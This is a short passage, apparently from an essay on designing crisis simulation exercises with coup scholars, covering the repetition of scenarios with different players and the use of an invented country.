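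Participants could also mistake a vivid story for a forecast. Running the same crisis several times with different players would show them how much the outcome varies. The organizers could set the crisis in an invented country and publish only which safeguards failed. The coup scholars might find an invented setting natural, since most of the coups they study happened outside the United States.
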